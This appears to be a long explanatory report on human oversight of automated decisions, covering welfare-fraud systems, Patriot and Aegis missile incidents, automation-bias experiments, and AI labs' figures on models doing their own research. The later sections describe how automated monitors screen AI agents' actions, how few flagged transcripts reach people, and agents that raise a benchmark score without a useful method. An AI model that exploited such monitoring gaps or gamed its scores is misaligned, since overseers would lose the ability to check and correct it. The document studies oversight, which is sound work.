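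The system looked accurate because few people appealed. In Michigan, appeals resolved only 4,955 fraud findings from the period, about 7% of the total. If judges upheld 8% of those, as in the audit, then for every 1,000 findings, 73 would have been appealed and the agency would have won about 6 of the appeals. The other 927 would have stood because nobody contested them. A manager who counted every surviving finding as correct would have put the system's accuracy at about 93%, even though the later review reversed most of the findings it examined. An office makes the same mistake when it measures its software by how often staff accept its recommendations, but the Michigan agency was also collecting money from people who had not contested the findings.

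The few people who did object usually got only their own cases corrected. Grant Bauserman, for whom the Michigan Supreme Court case is named, protested on time against a demand for $19,910. The hearing office sent his case back to the agency, which took his tax refund before the matter was resolved. The agency later declared its findings void and returned the money, but this did not prompt it to look for other people accused on the same basis. Australia's tribunal decisions also did little for later recipients, and Dutch courts upheld the error for years.

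Managers who received warnings about the rule itself had reasons to doubt them. The system appeared accurate and was bringing in money, and ministers or legislators had been promised savings or toughness on fraud. Admitting the error also became more expensive as past decisions accumulated. Stopping Robodebt in its first month would have meant withdrawing some letters, but by 2019 it meant giving up A$1.73 billion.

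In Australia and Michigan, a small random sample could have revealed the problem early. If a supervisor in Michigan had picked 20 findings that the computer made alone, obtained weekly wages and looked for evidence of intent, she would probably have reversed about 17. She would not have had to wait for anyone to appeal. But she would have had to set aside the averaged wages and the rule that silence meant fraud, which the agency's investigators did not do. The Dutch authority would have needed a checker who could also question how the law was interpreted, because a second official who applied the all-or-nothing rule would have reclaimed the same €10,000.

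## Comparisons between organisations: how culture changes the use of advice

Whether an official questions a score, or the rule behind it, depends partly on where she works. Attributing such differences to culture explains little unless the word refers to things an outsider could observe. In the welfare office, an outsider could find out who has the power to switch off the software, how many extra minutes and signatures an officer needs to override a score, and whether officers who override often get worse appraisals. He could also check whether the office rewards closing cases or deciding them correctly, and how long a junior officer's warning takes to reach someone who can act on it. After a mistake, he could see whether managers examine the software and the caseload or only the officer who handled the case.

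*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on four conditions that earlier researchers proposed for effective oversight. A reviewer must have the power to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, be in a fit state to act and want to do the job properly. An office can appoint a reviewer without meeting any of these conditions. An opinion article in FedScoop, *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance*, argues that somebody must also have the authority to suspend the whole system.

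### The Patriot and the Aegis

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how two US armed services use similar missile systems. The Army's Patriot fires missiles from the ground, and the Navy's Aegis fires them from ships. Both use radar to find aircraft and missiles, identify which are hostile and guide missiles to hit those targets. At the lowest level of automation, an operator identifies each object on the radar. At a higher level, the system picks out the threats and an operator decides whether to fire. At the highest, the system fires unless an operator stops it.

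On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The system had misclassified the plane as a missile that homes in on radars, and the unit had about a minute to decide. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the Patriot battery without hurting anyone. About a week after that, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 Patriot engagements. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) counts two in 11, apparently leaving out the F-16.

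Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, describes how the F/A-18 was lost despite a new safeguard. After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders put the launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Radar interference then created a false missile on the screen. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only that the units prepare. Because the system was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. While searching for the false target, its missile found and hit the F/A-18.

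When the Army introduced the Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. According to Hawley, the engineers had adapted that mode from a system for defending against nuclear missiles, where a mistaken shot mattered much less. Crews then used it against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army regarded the result as a triumph. By 2002, automatic engagement was the default. Hawley says the Army also gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. An Army inquiry later criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement. Kahn and colleagues conclude that operators learned to react quickly and trust the system without question. In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was only in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed its wrong identification.

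The Navy gave people a larger role. Several trained sailors help identify an object on the Aegis radar, and they can do so by hand even when the system is running automatically. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be faulty.

| | Army's Patriot | Navy's Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Official preference | Automatic engagement by default | Decisions by people |
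| Training | Rote drills, with trust in the system | Continual training, with warnings that equipment can fail |
| Automation of identification | One automatic mode | Three functions that crews can switch on separately |
| Accident | Two aircraft in 2003, 3 deaths | Iranian airliner in 1988, 290 deaths |
| Time to decide | About 1 minute (Tornado) | About 4 minutes |

### How much of the difference is culture

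Two organisations can clearly use similar machines in different ways, but it is much less clear whether the Navy's way is safer. In the Navy's worst accident, the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, killing almost a hundred times as many people as the Patriot incidents did. The Patriot had two or three incidents in about a dozen engagements, but Kahn and colleagues do not give an accident rate for the Aegis to compare with this.

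The jobs also differed. The Patriot had to stop ballistic missiles, which may arrive before a person can identify them, and the Army gave this as its reason for preferring automatic mode. A Navy crew defending against the same missiles in the same crowded airspace might also have chosen automatic mode. The machines differed too, since Patriot crews had fewer ways to automate part of the work and do the rest themselves.

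People can distrust a machine without being cautious. The Navy's manual required crews to assume an aircraft was an enemy if it did not give the correct electronic reply and time was short. Someone who followed this instruction could doubt the equipment and still shoot down an airliner. The manual came out three years after the Vincennes accident, so it is weak evidence of what that crew believed.

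The Army's own history supports a cultural explanation better than the comparison with the Navy does. The Army went from forbidding automatic mode to making it the default after a success that it interpreted too generously. This evidence is also imperfect, because in the meantime the Army had upgraded the Patriot and given it the task of shooting down ballistic missiles.

Warnings also failed to reach senior levels. In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of using the Patriot in automatic mode and raised the problem with the system's developers, but he "got nowhere". After the 2003 incidents, one of the Army's investigators told him that the paper had predicted everything. Hawley has an obvious interest in this story, but his warning predated the incidents.

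The two services' cultures also looked alike in how they reviewed errors. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to "ready", because he did not abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. According to Ding, the Navy's 153-page report on the Vincennes mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions the company that developed the Aegis. An organisation that looks for causes only among the people at the controls is unlikely to fix other causes.

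### Mistakes built in before anyone uses the system

Ding argues that researchers have paid too much attention to military crews and too little to how the armed forces buy software. In the usual "waterfall" process, officials write detailed requirements, a contractor builds the system, and its future users test it near the end. By then, changing the basic design is slow and expensive.

The Vincennes is his strongest example. The Aegis correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. Matt Jaffe, an engineer with combat experience, had argued during development for a display of an aircraft's rate of climb or descent. The Aegis did not have one, so operators had to work it out in their heads or on paper by comparing altitudes from different moments. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* also attributes the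 accident to an overly complex display. If this is right, the crew may have misread the advice rather than rejected it, and the case is poor evidence of algorithm aversion.

Ding makes a similar argument about the Patriot. Tests had shown that it could mistake aircraft for radar-seeking missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or included it in crews' training. With a minute to decide and little other information, even an excellent crew would have struggled to overrule the system. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that reviewers should certify military AI before the government awards a contract, because the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in use.

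Culture and design are less separate than Ding's argument suggests. Poor communication between users and developers can keep bad news from passing between organisations, just as it can within one. In the Gulf War, a timing error in the Patriot's software grew when crews ran it for long periods without a restart. Specialists had written a fix but did not rush to release it because they doubted that anyone would run the system for so long. An Iraqi missile got through and killed 28 soldiers.

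Ding's more hopeful case is the software that scheduled flights for the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. It began to fail as the number of flights grew. The developers, whose Air Force unit had built it through repeated testing with users, fixed it within 12 hours with help from the people using it. This was one mission, as Ding acknowledges, and four cases chosen by a researcher cannot show how often close contact with users prevents accidents. But the point also applies to offices. The Home Office's asylum summaries did not link statements to the transcript, and encouragement from managers would not have made them easier to check.

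### Experiments on accountability

Experiments can vary one part of culture while keeping the machine the same. Psychologists led by Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier did this in flight simulations. They first studied how people behave when nobody has made them specially accountable.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students had to keep a simulated aircraft on target while responding to 100 events on their gauges and map. Half had an automated aid that told them when to act. The aid was right about 88 events, silent about six and wrong about six. The researchers told the students that the aid could fail but that the other instruments were always accurate.

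Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 events on average, against 83.7 for students without it. The gain came entirely from the events where the aid was right. On the 12 where it failed, aided students got fewer than six right, while unaided students got almost all of them right. The aided students underestimated the aid, guessing that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%, but they still followed four of its six wrong instructions. Convincing staff that software is fallible may therefore do little to make them check it.

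In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students they would have to justify their performance afterwards. Students accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of omission and commission. Making students accountable for something else, such as their response times, did not have this effect. The researchers assigned the conditions at random, so they could attribute the difference to accountability.

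*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* found a similar benefit among 52 students who identified friendly and enemy forces. Students made more mistakes with an aid that was right 60% of the time than with one right 80% of the time, unless they were accountable for the results.

Accountability had a weaker effect on professionals. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that making airline pilots accountable in a simulator did not significantly change their performance. Pilots are already responsible for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter's instruction may add little. Pilots who said they felt personally accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This is only a correlation, and careful pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. An agency that tells its officials they are accountable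 should not expect the improvement the students showed.

How people use advice also depends on whom they answer to. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, by Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, notes that people who try to anticipate someone else's preferences may make worse decisions. Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, found that accountability makes people more self-critical mainly when they don't know what their audience wants to hear and believe it cares about accuracy. The public servants behind Robodebt were accountable to ministers, but knew the ministers wanted savings.

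For the welfare office, this suggests asking officers to explain a random sample of their decisions to someone with no stake in the outcome. The sample should include cases where they accepted the score, so that officers cannot avoid questions by accepting it.

Adding people may help less than the Navy's staffing implies. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to make omission and commission errors. Training that explained automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This fits the laboratory evidence that people question bad advice more easily than they notice missing advice.

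### Workload and targets

Reviewers who want to check carefully also need time to do it. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people monitored an automated system that occasionally failed. They missed many failures when they had two other tasks to do by hand, but few when monitoring was their only job. People with the same attitudes could therefore look complacent or careful depending on their workload.

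Faas and colleagues had 12 psychologists and computer scientists oversee an AI that graded student tests. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every grade, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistake the AI was prone to make, or to concentrate on borderline grades. The study examined their experiences, so it does not show which method catches the most errors. The approach they preferred would miss faults that nobody had seen before.

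A target can limit how much staff check, whatever the organisation's culture. Suppose the welfare officer needs 30 minutes to read a file properly and six to skim the summary. In an eight-hour day, she could read 16 files. If her target were 30 cases, she could read at most 12 (40%) and would have to skim the other 18, even if her manager sincerely told her to check everything.

Fatigue played some part in the collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain with an oil tanker in 2017, which killed ten sailors. Ding reports that the ship's region was short of staff and that investigators found the bridge crew acutely tired. The controls were also confusing and the crew poorly trained on them, so nobody can say how much difference more sleep would have made.

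Too little work also causes trouble. The general in charge of the Army's air defence school described the Patriot crews' job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. He wanted to know how to make the crews vigilant at the right moment. Hawley, like Bainbridge, thought it was unreasonable to expect this of people.

### High reliability

Some organisations do dangerous work for years with very few accidents. In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley began to study aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants to find out how. The researchers called them high-reliability organisations. These organisations look for small failures instead of waiting for large ones, and they let the person who knows most about a problem take charge, whatever her rank. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) report that even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier's deck can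 halt flight operations.

For AI advice, the theory predicts that staff in such an organisation will override the software more often when it is wrong, and that managers will hear about mistakes that did no harm. Its records may therefore show more errors than those of a careless organisation, at least at first. An agency that ranked its offices by the number of reported errors could punish the most reliable one.

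Hawley thinks that Patriot units fell far short of this standard in 2003 and still did in 2017. The Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong and taught trainees to question the system's identifications. But it had not made training much longer, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became expert. When tests departed from the script, crews still made the kinds of mistake that had caused the shootings.

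The theory has weaknesses as an explanation of safety. Researchers chose these organisations for their good safety records, so the studies cannot show how many others had the same habits and still had accidents. Ding adds that many of the military examples come from operations outside combat, where safety competes with few other goals. Letting staff depart from procedure can also reduce safety. The McCain's commander often ran the navigation system in backup mode, partly because he did not understand some of its automatic functions, and this removed safeguards that might have helped.

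### The normalisation of deviance

Other organisations become less careful without deciding to. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on a cold morning in January 1986. A rubber seal in one of the booster rockets failed, and seven astronauts died.

Hot gas had damaged the seals on earlier flights, although the design did not allow for any such damage. Each time, the shuttle came back safely. Engineers and managers analysed the damage, found reasons to accept it and judged the next flight against that new standard. On the night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the rockets recommended waiting for warmer weather. They could not prove that the seals would fail, and their managers overruled them. Vaughan called this gradual acceptance of damage the normalisation of deviance. She thought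 that people had mostly followed the rules, rather than knowingly breaking them to save time, and that each step had seemed reasonable because it was so close to the previous one.

The Patriot's history looks similar. Hawley mentions reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in 1991, but no shooting followed and the Army's confidence grew. Pilots disliked flying near Patriot units because the radars so often locked on to them. This information was available for years, and people got used to it.

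In the welfare office, the process might begin with a backlog. Officers are supposed to read every file, but for a month they rely on the summaries in the 400 simplest cases. Suppose they wrongly stop payments to eight people (2%) because the summaries left something out. If each person has a 7% chance of appealing, about the rate for fraud findings in Michigan, there is a 56% chance that none of them will appeal. If none did, the office would probably conclude that reading simple files had been a waste of time, and it might start relying on summaries for harder cases too.

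The theory therefore predicts that checking will decline most where the software usually works and mistakes take a long time to discover. An auditor could test this by comparing how many files officers open with how many the rules require, and seeing whether the gap grows after each month without a reported mistake. Vaughan's evidence is very detailed, but it comes from one organisation and one disaster. It is also easy, after an accident, to pick out the warnings that mattered from the many that did not.

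### Accidents that good culture cannot prevent

Charles Perrow, another sociologist, doubted that culture could make some technologies safe. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he described two properties of dangerous systems: complexity, which means that parts affect each other in unexpected ways, and tight coupling, which means that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. Unexpected problems require people on the spot to use their judgement, while fast-moving ones require central control and strict procedures. Perrow thought that an organisation could not do both at once, so a system with both properties would have accidents however good its staff were.

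He also warned that safeguards can make matters worse by adding complexity. The loss of the F/A-18 is a good example. Putting the launchers on standby was a sensible precaution, but it meant that an order to get ready had the same effect as an order to fire. The accident also required a false radar track, an officer who did not know or remember which mode the unit was in, and a plane in the wrong place.

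Ding accepts that this incident resembles a normal accident but disputes that the loss of the Tornado does, because tests had revealed the fault that caused it. Hawley uses Perrow's term for both but also blames poor training and misplaced trust, which the Army could have changed. These views are compatible if culture affects how often accidents happen but cannot prevent all of them. Perrow's theory is hard to test further, because a long run without accidents does not refute it and almost any accident looks complicated afterwards.

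Most decisions about benefits are not tightly coupled. A welfare officer can usually wait a day for a missing letter, and the office can restore a payment it stopped by mistake, though perhaps not before the claimant has missed his rent. Robodebt and the Dutch scandal lasted for years, so better-run organisations would have had time to stop them. Perrow's pessimism applies less to offices like these than to a Patriot crew with one minute to decide.

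An office can lose this advantage by linking its systems. If one program writes the summary, another turns it into a score and a third stops the payment overnight, an error in the summary can cut off a claimant's money before anyone has read the file. The office could restore some time to catch errors by giving claimants two weeks' notice, with the evidence attached, before any payment stops.

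## AI labs' own data on research work done by their models

AI labs have already linked their systems in this way. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Claude writes most of the new code, and an automated Claude reviewer reads each proposed change before it is added to the codebase. Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have both published figures on how much of their research work their models do.

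Research requires both execution (writing and running the code for an experiment) and judgement (deciding which experiment to run, whether to trust the result and when to give up on an idea). A model can be good at one and bad at the other. For example, it might correctly run an experiment that wasn't worth running. A lab's key decisions depend mostly on judgement, but most published figures measure execution because it is easier to count.

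### Anthropic's staff in August 2025

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Survey respondents said they used Claude in about 60% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. But more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work to it. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* offered answers in bands of 20 percentage points, so this was the lowest answer available and could include staff who could fully delegate none of their work. Respondents may also have differed on whether a task counts as fully delegated if somebody glances at the result.

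Staff tended to give Claude tasks that were boring, unimportant or easy to check, and to keep strategy and design for themselves. A security engineer said Claude once proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", and that only an experienced person would have recognised the problem.

Some Anthropic staff worried about losing the experience they gained from fixing difficult bugs by hand. They used to read a lot of code that turned out to be irrelevant to the bug, which taught them how the whole system worked, but Claude now took them straight to the bug. People need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose those skills by relying on it, which Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". Bainbridge made the same argument about plant operators in 1983. A few engineers occasionally worked without Claude to stay in practice, while others thought they could relearn the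 skills if they needed them.

The survey was not anonymous, and people with strong opinions about Claude were probably more likely to reply. Anthropic has also replaced the models respondents were using several times since then, so the survey is now mainly useful as a baseline.

### Writing code and running experiments

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and not their quality.

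Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has modelled what the eightfold figure implies for research, though some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusions. Suppose a researcher used to spend half her time on code and half on other work, and every project needs the two in fixed proportions. Even if coding became instant, she could complete at most twice as many projects, and so produce at most twice as much code. An eightfold increase therefore means that the work has changed. Staff may be trying out more ideas in code instead of thinking longer about a few, or building things they would not have bothered with before. In the 2025 survey, staff estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened without Claude.

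Anthropic also measures execution directly by giving each new model a small AI training program and asking it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic cautions that these multiples depend on how inefficient the original program was. The test requires little judgement about goals, because Anthropic sets the goal and measures success with a timer.

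In another project, Anthropic gave Claude agents more freedom, letting them design all their own experiments to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. If those were 60% and 80%, closing half the gap would mean reaching 70%. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, which cost about $18,000.

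People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to the larger models in Anthropic's products. The agents were very good at raising the score, but a researcher would still have had to judge whether a high score meant the method was useful.

Anthropic also reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model graded the sessions and counted a session as a success if Claude clearly completed the task without needing corrections. The grader might therefore have counted some sessions as successes because the engineer didn't notice a mistake and so didn't correct it. An office has the same problem if it measures its software's accuracy by how often staff accept the recommendations. Anthropic's staff have been correcting Claude less often, which could mean that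 Claude is making fewer mistakes, that staff are checking less, or both.

### Reviewing the code

Anthropic says human review of code has become a bottleneck. An engineer who used to spend 45 minutes a day reading her colleagues' code would need six hours to read eight times as much at the same speed.

The difficulty of reviewing agents' work has spread beyond engineering. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August 2026 agents did six hours of interactive work with staff for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. They have responded by building tools to monitor the agents' work. Reading all of the output would still not be an independent check.

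Anthropic uses an automated reviewer for some of its code review. In a retrospective analysis, it found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. Engineers had missed all of these bugs, so this looks like a benefit. But Anthropic does not say how often the reviewer would have objected to sound code. That rate matters because a reviewer that flagged a third of all changes at random would also have caught about a third of the bugs.

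The reviewer may also do worse on new code. Anthropic says its engineers wrote the code that caused those incidents, but Claude now writes most of the code. If Claude models both write and review the code, they may have the same blind spots.

### The test on 129 research moments

Some of Anthropic's evidence about judgement comes from real research sessions between January and March 2026, in which a researcher worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic looked for moments when the researcher went in an unhelpful direction and later corrected course, and found 129.

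It then showed various Claude models the session up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the AI's suggestion or the researcher's actual choice was the better next step. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice in 51% of the 129 moments (about 66). Mythos Preview beat it in 64% (about 83) in April 2026. With so few moments, chance alone could move either percentage by about eight points.

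Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so the 64% does not mean that the model has better judgement than they do. Suppose two equally good researchers each make the right choice 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. If someone looks only at the moments when the first chose badly, the second will have chosen well in 70% of them and will seem far better.

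Anthropic acknowledges that this was not a fair comparison. It also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview won 64% of the time when researchers had gone wrong and 20% of the time when their next move had been strong, it would win more than half the time overall only if researchers went wrong in over two-thirds of all moments.

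The judging is another weakness. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to guess where they would have led. The judge also had access to the results of the researchers' own moves. This may have made the models look too good in the first test, where those moves had failed, and too bad in the second, where they had worked. A Claude judge may also be biased toward the kinds of suggestion that Claude makes, though the 20% result shows that it did not always favor the AI.

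The researchers were already working with Claude, so its advice may have led to some of their detours. The test therefore does not compare the models with people working alone. It also does not show whether researchers would do better if they saw the models' suggestions.

The increase from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone because both models were tested on the same moments. It is reasonable evidence that Claude is getting better at suggesting a next step when a researcher is stuck.

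### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing an estimate of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the estimate alongside figures on oversight and computing power. The estimate uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction, and at AL4 it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

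Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26% of the work in Anthropic's index was at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% was at AL3 or AL4. None was at AL5. Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages, and notes that its own models did the rating.

The levels describe who did the work but not how well. A team whose supervisor approves everything could get the same rating as one whose supervisor catches every serious mistake. A rise in the index could therefore mean Claude has become more reliable or staff have become less careful.

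The oversight figures have a similar limitation, because they don't show whether the right cases reach human reviewers. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked each action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 over the month. A second monitor flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. That may be enough if the automated review picks out the right 50. To find out, Anthropic would need people to examine a random sample of the cases that did not reach them.

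### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports similar findings. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Researchers were also running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company had much more computing power too, so agents alone do not explain the increase.

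OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But among successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may include many of those where judgement matters most.

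An intervention may have kept a task from failing or only slightly improved the result, so the figure does not show how many tasks would have failed without one. To find out, OpenAI could let agents finish a random sample of tasks without intervention and have people check the results.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by kind of work, and high-level planning made up a very small fraction of the text. This suggests that people still do most of the planning, but the amount of text is a poor measure of influence. If a researcher follows an agent's one-sentence recommendation to abandon a project, that sentence affects the research more than the 5,000 lines of code the agent then writes for the replacement.

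OpenAI says people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy systems. It does not measure how often they make these decisions by accepting an agent's recommendation.

### What developers believed and what METR measured

Both companies rely partly on what their staff say about their own productivity, which can be badly wrong. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* ("Does AI really make coding faster?") describes a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025 with 16 software developers. The developers had contributed for years to the large open-source projects they worked on. They listed tasks they needed to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

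The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, but tasks took them 19% longer when they could use it. Afterwards, they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

The slowdown result is out of date. The models were far weaker than current ones, and the developers knew their projects unusually well, which left less for the AI to add. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) refers to new data on how AI "accelerates" developers, which suggests that METR no longer considers a slowdown typical. The more lasting lesson is that experienced developers who had just done a task misjudged whether the tool had helped or slowed them down. Better models won't necessarily make their users better judges of this.

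Anthropic's February 2026 risk report based a conclusion about its model's research abilities mainly on a survey of 16 staff. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on this kind of evidence. It objected to the survey's sample size and wording, and noted that its own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

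In March 2026, 130 Anthropic research staff estimated how much more they could produce with Mythos Preview than without AI. The median estimate was about four times as much. Anthropic said the true figure was probably somewhat lower and cited METR's research as one reason.

### An outside assessment of Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). In informal polls, staff using the best internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

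| | What people reported | What somebody measured |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trial, 2025 | Tasks took 20% less time | Tasks took 19% more time |
| Anthropic, spring 2026 | About 4 times as much output as without AI | 8 times as much merged code per engineer as in 2024 |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Around 12 times as productive as without AI | Benchmark scores rising 1.9 times as fast as before |

Only the first row compares two measures of the same thing. Both figures in the last row could be right, because if AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go about twice as fast. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's gain is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

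METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. It ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause. It also warned that its benchmark index may exaggerate the real improvement because the tasks it covers are easy to check. This limitation is especially important here because decisions about which research to pursue are hard to check.

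On judgement, METR found that AI mostly assisted researchers and did not replace them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his reply in full.

METR had far better access than most outsiders, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing the details would reveal commercial secrets and could help other companies go faster. That reason is plausible, but the public still has to trust METR's judgement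 where the evidence was most ambiguous.

METR found that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates" the acceleration of AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A company may want to impress investors but also avoid alarming regulators, so outsiders cannot assume that its figures always overstate, or always understate, how much its models do.

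### What a measure of judgement would require

*When AI builds itself* argues that weak judgement may not hold AI back for long. Most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and Claude already does that kind of work well. Even if its judgement never improved, people could spend their time setting the direction while it did the rest. This is a good argument that research will speed up, but the speedup would make the quality of the remaining human decisions more important, because each researcher would direct more work and could waste more of it on a bad idea.

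The labs' published figures are weak evidence of whether their decisions are getting better. Each company chooses what to count, and its own models do much of the grading. If a company changes the grading model, the score may change even when the work has not. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, argue that existing data may not show whether human oversight can keep pace with faster research, and propose measures to track this.

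A lab could test judgement by choosing random moments from research sessions, including ones when nothing had gone wrong. The researcher would write down her next step before seeing the model's suggestion, then make a final choice. The lab would try all the options where practical, and researchers from outside the project would assess the results without knowing who had proposed what. This would show how well the researcher and the model each did alone, and whether she did better with its advice. The test would work best for small experiments with quick results. For a training run that takes months and much of the company's computing power, the lab could rarely try the option it had rejected.

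## How AI labs decide on risk and release

A lab also can't both release a model and withhold it to compare the results. It can withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous, but it can't undo what people have already done with it. Letting staff use a new model internally is also a key decision, because the model may then help build its successors and test whether they are safe.

Anthropic has published the steps in its decisions on risk and release, with the job titles of the people responsible, so outsiders can see who has the power to reject a risk assessment and when.

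### From evaluation to signature

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on all its released models and some that only its staff use. It also publishes system cards, which describe the abilities and safety of particular models.

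One risk is that AI could speed up AI research so much that nobody has time to deal with the dangers. The policy's threshold for this is a model that could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic (2026) later clarified that this means AI abilities improving twice as fast, not researchers becoming twice as productive. Staff run tests and gather other evidence about each risk before the following steps begin.

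| Step | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Anthropic's own subject experts | Assess the risks and draft the report |
| Feedback | Other staff, and usually trusted outsiders | Look for weak methods and missing evidence |
| Approval | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Judge whether the assessment is adequate and decide on development and release |
| Notification | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Receive the decision, the report and the internal feedback |

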